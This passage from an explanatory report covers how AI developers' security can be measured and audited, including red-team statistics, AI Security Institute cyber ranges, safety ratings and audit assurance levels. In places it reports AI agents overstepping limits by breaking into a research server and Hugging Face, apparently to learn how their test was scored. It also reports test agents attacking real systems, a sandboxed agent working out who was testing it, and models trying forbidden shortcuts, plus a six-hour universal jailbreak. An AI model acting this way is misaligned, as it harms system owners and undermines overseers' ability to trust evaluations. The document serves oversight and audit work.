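Other outcomes cannot be counted. At the October hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said that a review of hundreds of millions of transcripts had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its models. He could not say whether customers had used the models to gain such access, because the company keeps no data for some customers. This protects their privacy, but it means that some victims go uncounted. It is also impossible to count the researchers who kept quiet because they knew their employer was watching, or to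 put a yearly figure on the concentration of power. Anyone judging the standard has to rely on testimony and argument for these outcomes.

Even so, the number of days between discovering a breach and reporting it is much easier to establish than the probability of theft, which the economic standard requires.

### Who decides what counts as ethical

The other main objection is that nobody has the authority to define ethical outcomes. People disagree about ethics, but less about these cases than the objection implies. OpenAI apologised for the Medicare breach, and nobody in the dispute defended leaving the agency unaware for months. People disagree much more about how closely a company may watch its staff, or who should control a model that no one else can match.

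Security decisions involve ethical choices even when people refuse to define an ethical standard. Someone at OpenAI decided when to write to Services Australia, and in doing so put the company's wish to check its facts ahead of the agency's need to close a security hole. Without a public standard, the developer makes such choices alone, and it has a direct interest in the outcome.

People who bear a risk have the best claim to accept or refuse it when a developer can identify them in advance. Penetration testers already ask their permission, and employees can have a say through elected representatives. When the people at risk are unknown, as they are when an agent might reach any server, a legislature is the least bad substitute. It can be wrong, and it represents only one country: Australia's parliament does not represent the owners of servers in Ghana. But voters can remove it, and it can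 hear the parties in public. Australia's parliamentary committee took evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic in open hearings before it wrote to the prime minister on 12 October, and Piper Alderman notes that each of the six duties the government later announced reflects a recommendation in that letter. The Dumfries participants also consulted one another, but in confidence.

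## How security can be measured

Evidence of how hard a developer's systems are to break into comes from the controls it has in place, how its systems hold up under test attacks, and its record of breaches. The number of days between a breach and its disclosure shows how candid the developer is, not how secure its systems are.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Controls in place | The company does what it claims, for example by letting 20 people copy the weights instead of 300 | Whether the controls would stop a capable attacker |
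| Resistance under attack | A particular attacker succeeded or failed on a particular date | How a different attacker would do, or the same one a year later |
| Record of breaches | Which defences have failed and what damage followed | Whether there were breaches that nobody noticed |

### Controls and breaches

Controls are the easiest to check. NIST's catalogue, SP 800-53, lists about 1,000 of them in 20 families, and an inspector can check them one by one. But IAPS noted in 2023 that it is hard to judge which threats a list covers when it is organised by activity. An inspector can instead start from known attack techniques and ask which control stops each one. This exposes gaps better but misses accidents.

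Counting controls is also misleading if one event can disable several of them. IAPS gives the example of an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961 and dropped two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft made two more ineffective, and only the last prevented detonation. An AI developer could similarly have four controls protecting its weights that all depend on one administrator's account.

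A record of breaches is most useful for showing where defences fail. ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had* cites the latest annual report of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in remote services. A developer can start by closing any of these routes it has left open.

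A lack of known breaches is weak evidence of security, because victims often don't know they have been breached. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks, while its warning service told 8,500 organisations that they might have been compromised. The two figures measure different things, and some of the warnings were probably false alarms, but they suggest that outsiders often notice first. For example, Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

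Suppose a weak developer has a 20% chance of a breach each year, a strong one has a 2% chance, and both notice only three breaches in ten. The weak developer will have no known breach in 94% of years, and the strong one in 99.4%. An observer who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be weak or strong should raise the probability that it is strong to only 51% after one year without a known breach, and to 57% after five. If developers noticed every breach, five years without one would still raise that probability only to 73%, because breaches are rare even at the weak developer.

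### What 60 failed attacks prove

Red-team tests produce evidence faster than waiting for real attacks does. Suppose a red team makes 60 independent attempts to reach a developer's weights and all fail. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the probability that all 60 fail is (1 − p)^60, which equals 5% when p is about 4.9%. If p were higher, the probability would be below 5%, so 4.9% is called the 95% upper bound on the success rate. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, when all have failed, gives nearly the same bound, 5%.

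The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the tests alone cannot rule out 5%. A 5% rate would be dangerous for a company that many people attack. If 50 real attackers a year each had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%.

To keep the yearly risk from 50 attacks below 5%, the developer needs each attack to have at most about a 0.1% chance of success. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence takes about 2,900 test attacks with no successes.

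| Clean tests | Upper bound on success per attack | Chance that at least one of 50 real attacks succeeds, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 92% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 2,920 | 0.1% | 5% |

The number of clean tests needed grows in proportion to the number of real attacks expected in a year, at about 58 tests per attack. A developer that expected only one attack a year would need 59. But if the attacker were a foreign intelligence service, the testers would have to imitate an intelligence service 59 times.

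Tests are much better at proving weakness than security. One successful attack shows that a way in exists, and the developer can then close it. But the repair, like any large software update, changes the system, so earlier clean results come from a system the developer no longer runs.

### How test attacks differ from real ones

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and that they resemble real attacks. Neither is usually true.

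Red teams reuse their tools and ideas. If 60 attempts consist of six methods tried ten times each, and a method that fails once will always fail, the team has effectively run only six tests. The upper bound then rises from 4.9% to 39%.

AI attackers make large numbers of tests affordable, but they don't solve this problem. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168 per run. At that price, 2,900 runs would cost a little under $500,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. But repeated runs of one model share its blind spots. When the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests frontier models, used several models to look for flaws in its own research platform, each found something worth fixing, but they had different strengths. A clean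 result from one model may therefore be weak evidence that another would find nothing.

Real attacks are also correlated. If 50 criminals all try the same published flaw, the yearly risk is closer to that of one attack than of 50, so the 92% figure is too high for them.

The second assumption, that tests resemble real attacks, fails mostly because testers follow rules. They work within an agreed scope and until an agreed date, and they don't normally bribe or threaten anyone. If one in ten real attackers uses a method the testers never try, and half of those attackers succeed, the true success rate is at least 5%, even if the testers have failed to break in a million times.

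Safety precautions can also make tests less realistic. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber test in which the institute gave agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring runs as they happened. It was right to do so, but its test agents now have less internet access than a real attacker would.

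Another difficulty with containment tests is that the agent may realise it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an open-source agent that the institute placed in a sandbox in the spring of 2026. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research timeline. An agent that knows this much might behave better during a test than it would elsewhere.

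Some differences between tests and real attacks make the tests harsher. A red team may start with employee credentials and the system's design documents, as RAND requires at SL3, while a real outsider would have to steal both. A developer that withstands such a test has stronger evidence of its security than the number of attempts alone suggests.

### Time, cost and skill

With enough effort, someone can break into almost any system, so it helps to measure how much effort a break-in takes. Time to compromise is how long a specified attacker needs to reach a specified goal. Cost is what the attacker has to spend, and skill is the expertise they need. RAND's five classes of attacker combine all three.

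The safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 provide an example of time to compromise. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that defeated its safeguards for every malicious cyber request they tried. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem. The six-hour figure therefore applies to the earlier safeguards, and no one outside OpenAI has published a figure for the updated ones.

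Cost figures need to include failed attempts. If an attack costs $100 to try and works three times in ten, the attacker pays about $333 per success on average.

Measures of effort are more informative than a pass or a fail because they can show gradual improvement. If testers took two days to break into a developer's network last year and ten days this year, the developer has made progress, even though they got in both times. But the comparison is fair only if the testers were equally skilled in both years. The AI Security Institute instead keeps the network the same and changes the attacker, to see how fast AI is improving.

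### The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks

The AI Security Institute's "The Last Ones" simulates a small company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The AI model starts with access to the network and must do the rest alone. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports. Other models soon finished too, so the institute built harder networks, the hardest of which is Zero Energy.

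| Simulation | Model | Results published in 2026 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 of 10 (16 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | April, then May | 2 of 10, then 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December | None |
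| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 12 of 12 |

The first GPT-5.5 figure comes from Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), and the second from the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

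Ten runs are too few for fine comparisons. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and six in ten with a rate between 26% and 88%, so luck could explain part of the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview. The Zero Energy results are less uncertain, because 12 successes in 12 put the true rate above 78% with 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as for 60 failed attacks. GPT-6 Astra also had a twelfth run, but Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut it short.

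The Last Ones was an easy target because it had no defenders or defensive software, models were not penalised for setting off alarms, and its builders had planted a route through it. Zero Energy had stronger controls, including automated protection on its machines and a dedicated workstation for administrators. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that nobody had deliberately planted a way in. The models had to find their own, and they devised new techniques to do it.

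Even so, several features of Zero Energy made it easier to attack than a well-run network:

- No person or AI system was watching for the intruder or responding to it.
- The institute had turned off one of Windows' main protections for passwords because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The machines lacked any security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.
- An error in the router's setup let the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no login credentials.
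- The institute tested the models without the safeguards that limit cyberattacks in OpenAI's public versions.

Other features may have made Zero Energy harder to attack than a real network. Real networks have old, unmaintained equipment and employees who open malicious attachments, and Zero Energy had neither. The models also had no internet access. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He also cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or that a model could evade a capable security team.

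A frontier developer should have such a team, so the results do not show that an AI agent could steal its weights. But they weaken the argument that a network is safe because breaking into it would take rare skill.

### How quickly a measurement goes out of date

The institute spent five months building the Zero Energy cybersecurity test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it on the first try. Its median run took 15.4 hours, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429. These runs fit within the budget and time of RAND's weakest class of attacker, a hobbyist with $1,000 and a few days, although a hobbyist could not get either model without its safeguards.

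Each measure of effort has fallen in its own way:

- **Skill.** Before April 2025, no model could complete the institute's expert-level tasks, which typically call for at least ten years' experience. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them.
- **Time.** The institute tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months.
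- **Cost.** The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model released five months later. On tasks that both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek $0.28, about a forty-fifth as much at advertised prices.

Suppose that a human expert would need 64 hours to break into a network and that current models can reliably complete 8-hour tasks. The length of task they can complete would have to double three times before they could break in, which would take two years at the slower rate and about 14 months at the faster one. Progress may be faster still, since Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both did much better than the faster rate predicted. The institute could not tell how much better, because its longest task takes 12 hours and Mythos Preview completed all six of the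 tasks of 8 hours or more on every attempt.

Spending limits on tests also usually make attacks look harder than they are. The institute has found that models achieve more with more computing power. A developer should therefore treat a measured time to compromise as an upper bound on the time an attacker would need.

Cheaper attacks also make thieves harder to deter. In the earlier example, about $90 million of security spending deterred a thief who had to spend $20 million per attempt. If AI cut that cost to $2 million, the developer would have to spend about $990 million to deter the same thief. Ten times as many attacks would also require ten times as many clean tests, about 29,000 instead of 2,900.

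Safeguards on the best models slow this down only until open-weight models catch up. Haigh expects open models to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. He advises organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

A measurement of attacker effort is of little use without its date, the attacker's tools and the test budget. "Ten days to compromise" could describe a strong network tested in 2026 or a mediocre one tested in 2024. Developers should repeat the test whenever a much better attacking model appears, to check whether the defences have improved fast enough. They should also repeat it with an unchanged older attacker, to check whether the defences have improved at all.

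### Public ratings

Most people will never see a developer's test results, so they rely on ratings. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, whose latest edition (July 2026) rated nine companies on 37 indicators.

| Company | Grade | Score (out of 4.3) | Previous grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
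| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | Not rated |

The AI Safety Index has no security category. Its six categories are risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The grades can still reflect changes in policy. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. But eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs in use.

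The timing of this edition shows how little a rating based on public material can reveal. It ranked OpenAI second in early July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had taken over a server on the company's research network and days before they broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers could not have known about the takeover because nothing about it was public.

Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, more than in any other category. The hypothetical developer that lets 300 people copy its weights might earn marks in this category for publishing its weak policy in detail. A developer that lets only 20 people copy its weights but discloses less could score lower, although its weights would be much harder to steal.

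The estimates by Ladish and Thiergart address theft directly and put most labs between SL2 and SL3. They are the closest thing to a second public rating, but they grade the industry as a whole, so customers and insurers can't use them to compare companies. The more recent estimate, Thiergart's, dates from 2025. An outsider could scan a company's public-facing servers for unpatched software and leaked passwords, but this would not reveal how many employees can copy the weights. Finding that out requires an inspection inside the company. Because the reliability of an inspection depends on its depth, researchers have proposed AI Assurance Levels to grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

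### Goodhart's law

Publishing a rating or setting a target also changes how people behave. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target.

Suppose a developer judges its security team by how many flaws it fixes each month. A minor flaw takes one hour to fix and a serious one takes 40, so with 400 hours available the team can fix 400 minor flaws or ten serious ones. Before the developer set this target, the number of fixes was a fair sign of how hard the team was working. Now the team scores highest by fixing 400 minor flaws and leaving every serious one unfixed. The monthly report shows a record number of repairs, but a thief's best routes into the system are still open.

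Red-team results can be distorted in the same way. A manager whose bonus depends on a clean test can hire a less aggressive team, exclude the weakest system from the scope, or schedule the test just after a round of repairs. None of this requires lying, because the report that every attack failed would be true.

AI agents also try to game the tests they are given. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test was scored. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that every model the AI Security Institute checked tried forbidden shortcuts.

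Dropping all targets would be worse than keeping ones that can be gamed, because a company that measures nothing can't tell whether its spending works. A developer can make its targets harder to game by having someone other than the security team choose the testers and the scope, and by running some tests without warning. It can also pair measures that are hard to game at the same time, such as the number of flaws fixed and the time a red team needs to get in. A security team could fix 400 minor flaws, for example, without slowing the red team down.

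## How security can be audited

Outsiders can't judge a developer's security from published documents alone, because the details they need would also help thieves. A list of every machine that holds a copy of the model weights, with the weaknesses of each, would help a spy even more than a customer. Few customers could interpret such a list anyway, since finding out who can copy a file may require reading thousands of lines of access rules.

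Other industries let an independent expert examine confidential information and publish a conclusion. For example, financial auditors check company bank records that investors don't see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same approach for frontier AI developers. Several of its nearly 50 contributors work for groups that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in the idea, but the paper also openly discusses how audits have failed elsewhere.

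### Audits and similar checks

Several kinds of check are easy to confuse with an audit:

- An evaluation measures something. A red team that tries to steal the weights is evaluating the defences, and it may never ask what the company has promised.
- Verification confirms a particular claim, such as that only 20 people can copy the weights.
- An audit combines the two. A qualified outsider gathers evidence from the company's records, systems and staff, checks its claims, and compares its practice with a standard.
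- A certificate is a statement that an organisation met a standard when someone last checked. The check may have been a full audit or, as with the flawed online shop that six scanning services certified, much less.
- Internal audit is a company's own check on its controls, by people who report to the board instead of to the managers they are checking.

An audit is only as demanding as the standard it uses. From 2028, auditors in Illinois will compare developers with their own frameworks, so a company with a weak policy can pass. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to verify a company's claims and also compare the company with the law and the industry's best practice. Otherwise, a company that claimed only to have thought about safety before releasing a product could get a clean report.

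### The January 2026 proposal

The proposal has eight principles:

1. Audits cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, behaviour the developer did not intend, failures of information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.
2. Auditors examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.
3. Each report states how much confidence it justifies.
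4. Auditors get deep access to secret information, under conditions that keep it secret.
5. Monitoring continues after the report, and a conclusion lapses when its assumptions stop being true.
6. Auditors are independent and expert.
7. Audits follow standard steps that another auditor could repeat, but auditors choose their own methods and can widen the scope if they find something unexpected.
8. Reports state their scope, exclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The board sees the full version and the public a summary.

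The second principle matters most for security, because an auditor who correctly assesses one part of a company can still be wrong about the whole. A developer might protect its public service well while leaving its training servers exposed. An auditor who looked only at the public service would find no problems, but a thief would target the training servers. OpenAI's July incident also began where customers couldn't see it.

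The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence a report deserves. Its costs are rough estimates, and its dates are January 2026 estimates of what was possible.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What the auditor can conclude | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, some internal documents, talks with key staff | She found no glaring problem in that system, assuming the company told the truth | Already |
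| AAL-2 | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the systems' inner workings, unredacted safety documents, samples of logs, interviews across departments | The company did what it said in the areas she sampled | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model, system, process and relevant employee | Her findings about the whole company are very probably right, and most concealment would have come to light | Perhaps early 2027, with heavy investment |
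| AAL-4 | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | The claim holds even if the company is trying hard to deceive her | Perhaps late 2027, with heavy investment |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They compare AAL-4 to arms treaty verification and think it might one day support an agreement between the United States and China.

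RAND's security levels describe how strong a developer's protection is, while assurance levels describe how sure an auditor is about that strength. An auditor could therefore establish at AAL-3 that a developer's security is very poor.

Suppose the developer with 300 copyists says it has closed that gap, but nobody knows whether it has. Closing the gap produces a combined net gain of $17 million a year for the company and everyone else, so a $1 million audit is worth its cost if there is more than about a 6% chance that the auditor finds the gap still open and the company then closes it. But the company is better off without an audit, because closing the gap costs the company more than it saves.

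### One claim at four levels

Suppose this developer claims that no single employee can copy the weights. It says that only 20 people may make copies and that each copy needs a second person's approval.

At AAL-1, the auditor reads the policy, talks to the people in charge and gets a signed statement that the policy is in force. She would notice if an internal document still listed 300 names. She takes the rest largely on trust, so she can report only that nothing she saw contradicted the claim.

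At AAL-2 an auditor can compare the policy with what people do. She might check the approvals for the last 30 copies of the weights, try to make a copy alone from an employee's account, and ask engineers how they get around the two-person rule when they are in a hurry. She would probably discover a rule that everyone ignores, but she could miss rarer failures because she checks only a sample. If copies of the weights could be in any of 2,000 storage locations, and five of those lack the two-person rule, an auditor who checks 100 at random has a 77% chance of missing all five. She would have to check about 900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

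At AAL-3, an auditor can examine every location and watch for new copies of the weights as they appear, but she still relies on the monitoring system. An administrator who can switch off the logs without anyone else's help might copy the weights without leaving a trace, and so might several employees working together.

At AAL-4, logs and hardware would reveal tampering, separate teams would check each other, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft. Brundage and colleagues give the example of someone carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. This tiny act would have huge consequences, and an auditor has to be confident that it did not happen. They call this the completeness problem, and it is a large part of why AAL-4 was infeasible when they wrote.

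Even a claim that passes all four levels may reassure people more than it should. The claim could remain true even if two employees worked together to copy the weights, and a foreign intelligence service could recruit two people. A useful report would explain this next to its conclusion.

### What outsiders can check today

Most outside assessments are at AAL-1 or below. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage by its own models among the first AAL-1 audits. METR saw the unredacted version, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. More commonly, an assessor queries a model for a few days or weeks under a confidential contract.

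The companies being assessed also shape how assessments are done. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. Its *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) makes recommendations that the company hopes will inform emerging standards. OpenAI knows a lot about testing models, so its advice may well be good, but a company that helps design its own assessment can leave out the parts that might reflect badly on it.

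For ordinary information security, companies can buy established checks such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls, or certification to ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Some leading AI developers have them, but Brundage and colleagues find that AI-specific checks, including those on the protection of weights, are far less developed. A customer can learn from the existing checks that a company manages passwords and laptops competently, but probably little about who can copy its model.

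### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring independent evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Such access would allow much more than AAL-1, because evaluators in the building could watch decisions being made and question the people making them.

The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Anthropic says this doesn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before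 control their own conclusions, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratory they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a favourable finding is deserved or influenced by the partnership.

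OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, although METR had proposed a broad survey |
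| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; it cannot publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These evaluators' access includes unreleased models and, where the work requires it, source code and training data. The redaction terms are better than the October reports suggested. OpenAI cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. Apollo's assignment comes close to AAL-2 in length and access.

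But thezvi says the evaluators' access is nothing like an employee's. They cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, OpenAI limits whom they may talk to, and nobody is checking whether it follows its own safety commitments. The gap is wider for security, because none of the four assignments covers who can copy the weights or whether the test network is properly sealed. METR had asked to study internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example, and that study would have come closest to covering security.

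Evaluators also need employees who are willing to talk. At AAL-2 or above, auditors depend on interviews to learn how practice differs from policy. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

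### Internal audit

Internal auditors avoid some of these problems because they already work for the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) describes how a frontier developer could adopt internal auditing, which is standard in banks and listed companies. A chief audit executive proposes a yearly plan based on the company's largest risks, the board approves it, and the auditors report to the board. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company is managing its risks, but it does not specify how.

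Gomez and colleagues separate checks on the model, on the systems around it and on the company's governance. Checks on the model go out of date fastest, cost the most and do nothing to protect the weights from theft. Checks on the systems cover weight protection. Access controls and logs change more slowly than models, and ordinary security auditors already have most of the skills needed to check them. An internal auditor could therefore test the two-person rule for copying weights sooner and more cheaply than she could test whether a model is deceptive.

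The internal audit function can be in-house, outsourced or mixed. In-house auditors expose fewer secrets, but outside auditors are more independent. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit on its own independent enough to give the public credible assurance. The certification of Boeing's 737 MAX supports their view. America's aviation regulator let Boeing employees certify parts of the aircraft on its behalf, and Boeing eventually certified 96% of them. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees described undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. Internal audit can still be valuable to a board that wants accurate information, but the public needs auditors whose salaries don't depend on their findings.

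### When the audited company pays

External auditors can also have a conflict of interest if the company they audit pays them. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor who expressed reservations about Enron's accounts risked losing Andersen both fees, and might also be criticising arrangements that Andersen's consultants had helped design.

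Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the sale of consulting to audit clients and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, who had largely regulated themselves until then. According to Brundage and colleagues, the reforms reduced some of the conflicts of interest, but auditors still depended on their clients for money, and the board's inspectors have repeatedly criticised careless work and box-ticking. Audits may have improved despite this criticism, since inspectors who look harder find more, but it does show that an oversight board can't make up for a bad payment model by itself.

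Auditors also find honest mistakes more reliably than fraud. Many investors believe a clean audit rules out fraud, but the auditor promises only reasonable assurance. Someone who reads "AAL-1" on a developer's website could similarly believe it rules out theft, even though an auditor at that level assumes the company isn't lying.

Auditors find it harder to stay independent in AI because there are so few clients. In other fields, independence rules often tighten when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to pay. Reuters reports that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would also tie each evaluator more closely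 to a single client.

Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay the auditors instead. Brundage and colleagues find insurers promising because an insurer loses money when it underestimates a risk. But an insurer has little reason to pay for audits of catastrophic risks that its policies don't cover. A levy run by a regulator avoids this problem but would require a new bureaucracy. There is little evidence on which arrangement works best. The proposal called for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, and Anthropic is at least discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

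Removing the fee would not remove all the pressure on auditors, because today's evaluators also depend on the company's goodwill for access. A non-profit that publishes a harsh report may not be invited back. Standard contracts would help if they set rules on access and publication that apply whatever the auditor finds. A rule that the company cannot choose its auditor would also help, and the September pledges did less to solve that part of the problem than any other.

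### Stale findings and checklists

An audit describes a company at one moment, but frontier developers change quickly. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so three could occur between annual audits. Target's certificate may have become outdated in the same way.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that each certificate should list the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. For the claim about copying weights, the conditions might be that no more than 20 people can make copies, that the approval software is the version the auditor tested, and that no new site stores the weights. Automated monitoring could check all three every day. However, nobody has agreed on which changes are big enough to matter. If every small change triggers a review, auditors will spend their time on trivia and companies will be tempted not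 to mention changes. If the threshold is too high, the certificate will become as out of date as the old kind.

Strict checklists encourage auditors to tick boxes, while loose ones let a company shop around for a lenient auditor. The proposal would fix the goals, leave the methods to the auditor's judgement, and add red-team tests, which can find attack routes that no checklist anticipated. Reuters reports that in September OpenAI said laboratories and assessors should agree on scope and access before testing. That is reasonable for planning, but an auditor who finds model weights on an unlisted server needs the right to investigate.

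### Too few auditors

The proposal estimates that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on independent assessment of frontier AI. Most of them test models, and they disagree about how much the tests show. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that evaluations become less accurate when they cover systems of several agents rather than single models, and called the situation "a mess". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to draw conclusions from the results that hold much beyond the test settings.

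The shortage is less severe for security. Penetration testers and security auditors are a large profession, and they can check access rules without knowing how to detect a scheming model. They lack experience with model weights, training clusters and agents. A lead auditor could bring them together with AI specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit. Many of those specialists own shares in the companies they would examine, so Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them contribute if they disclose the holding.

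An accreditation scheme could show which auditors are competent. California's legislature has considered two related bills from 2025. AB 1405, as introduced, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct. SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and that certified developers gain a defence against some injury lawsuits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer and others, also argues that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI.

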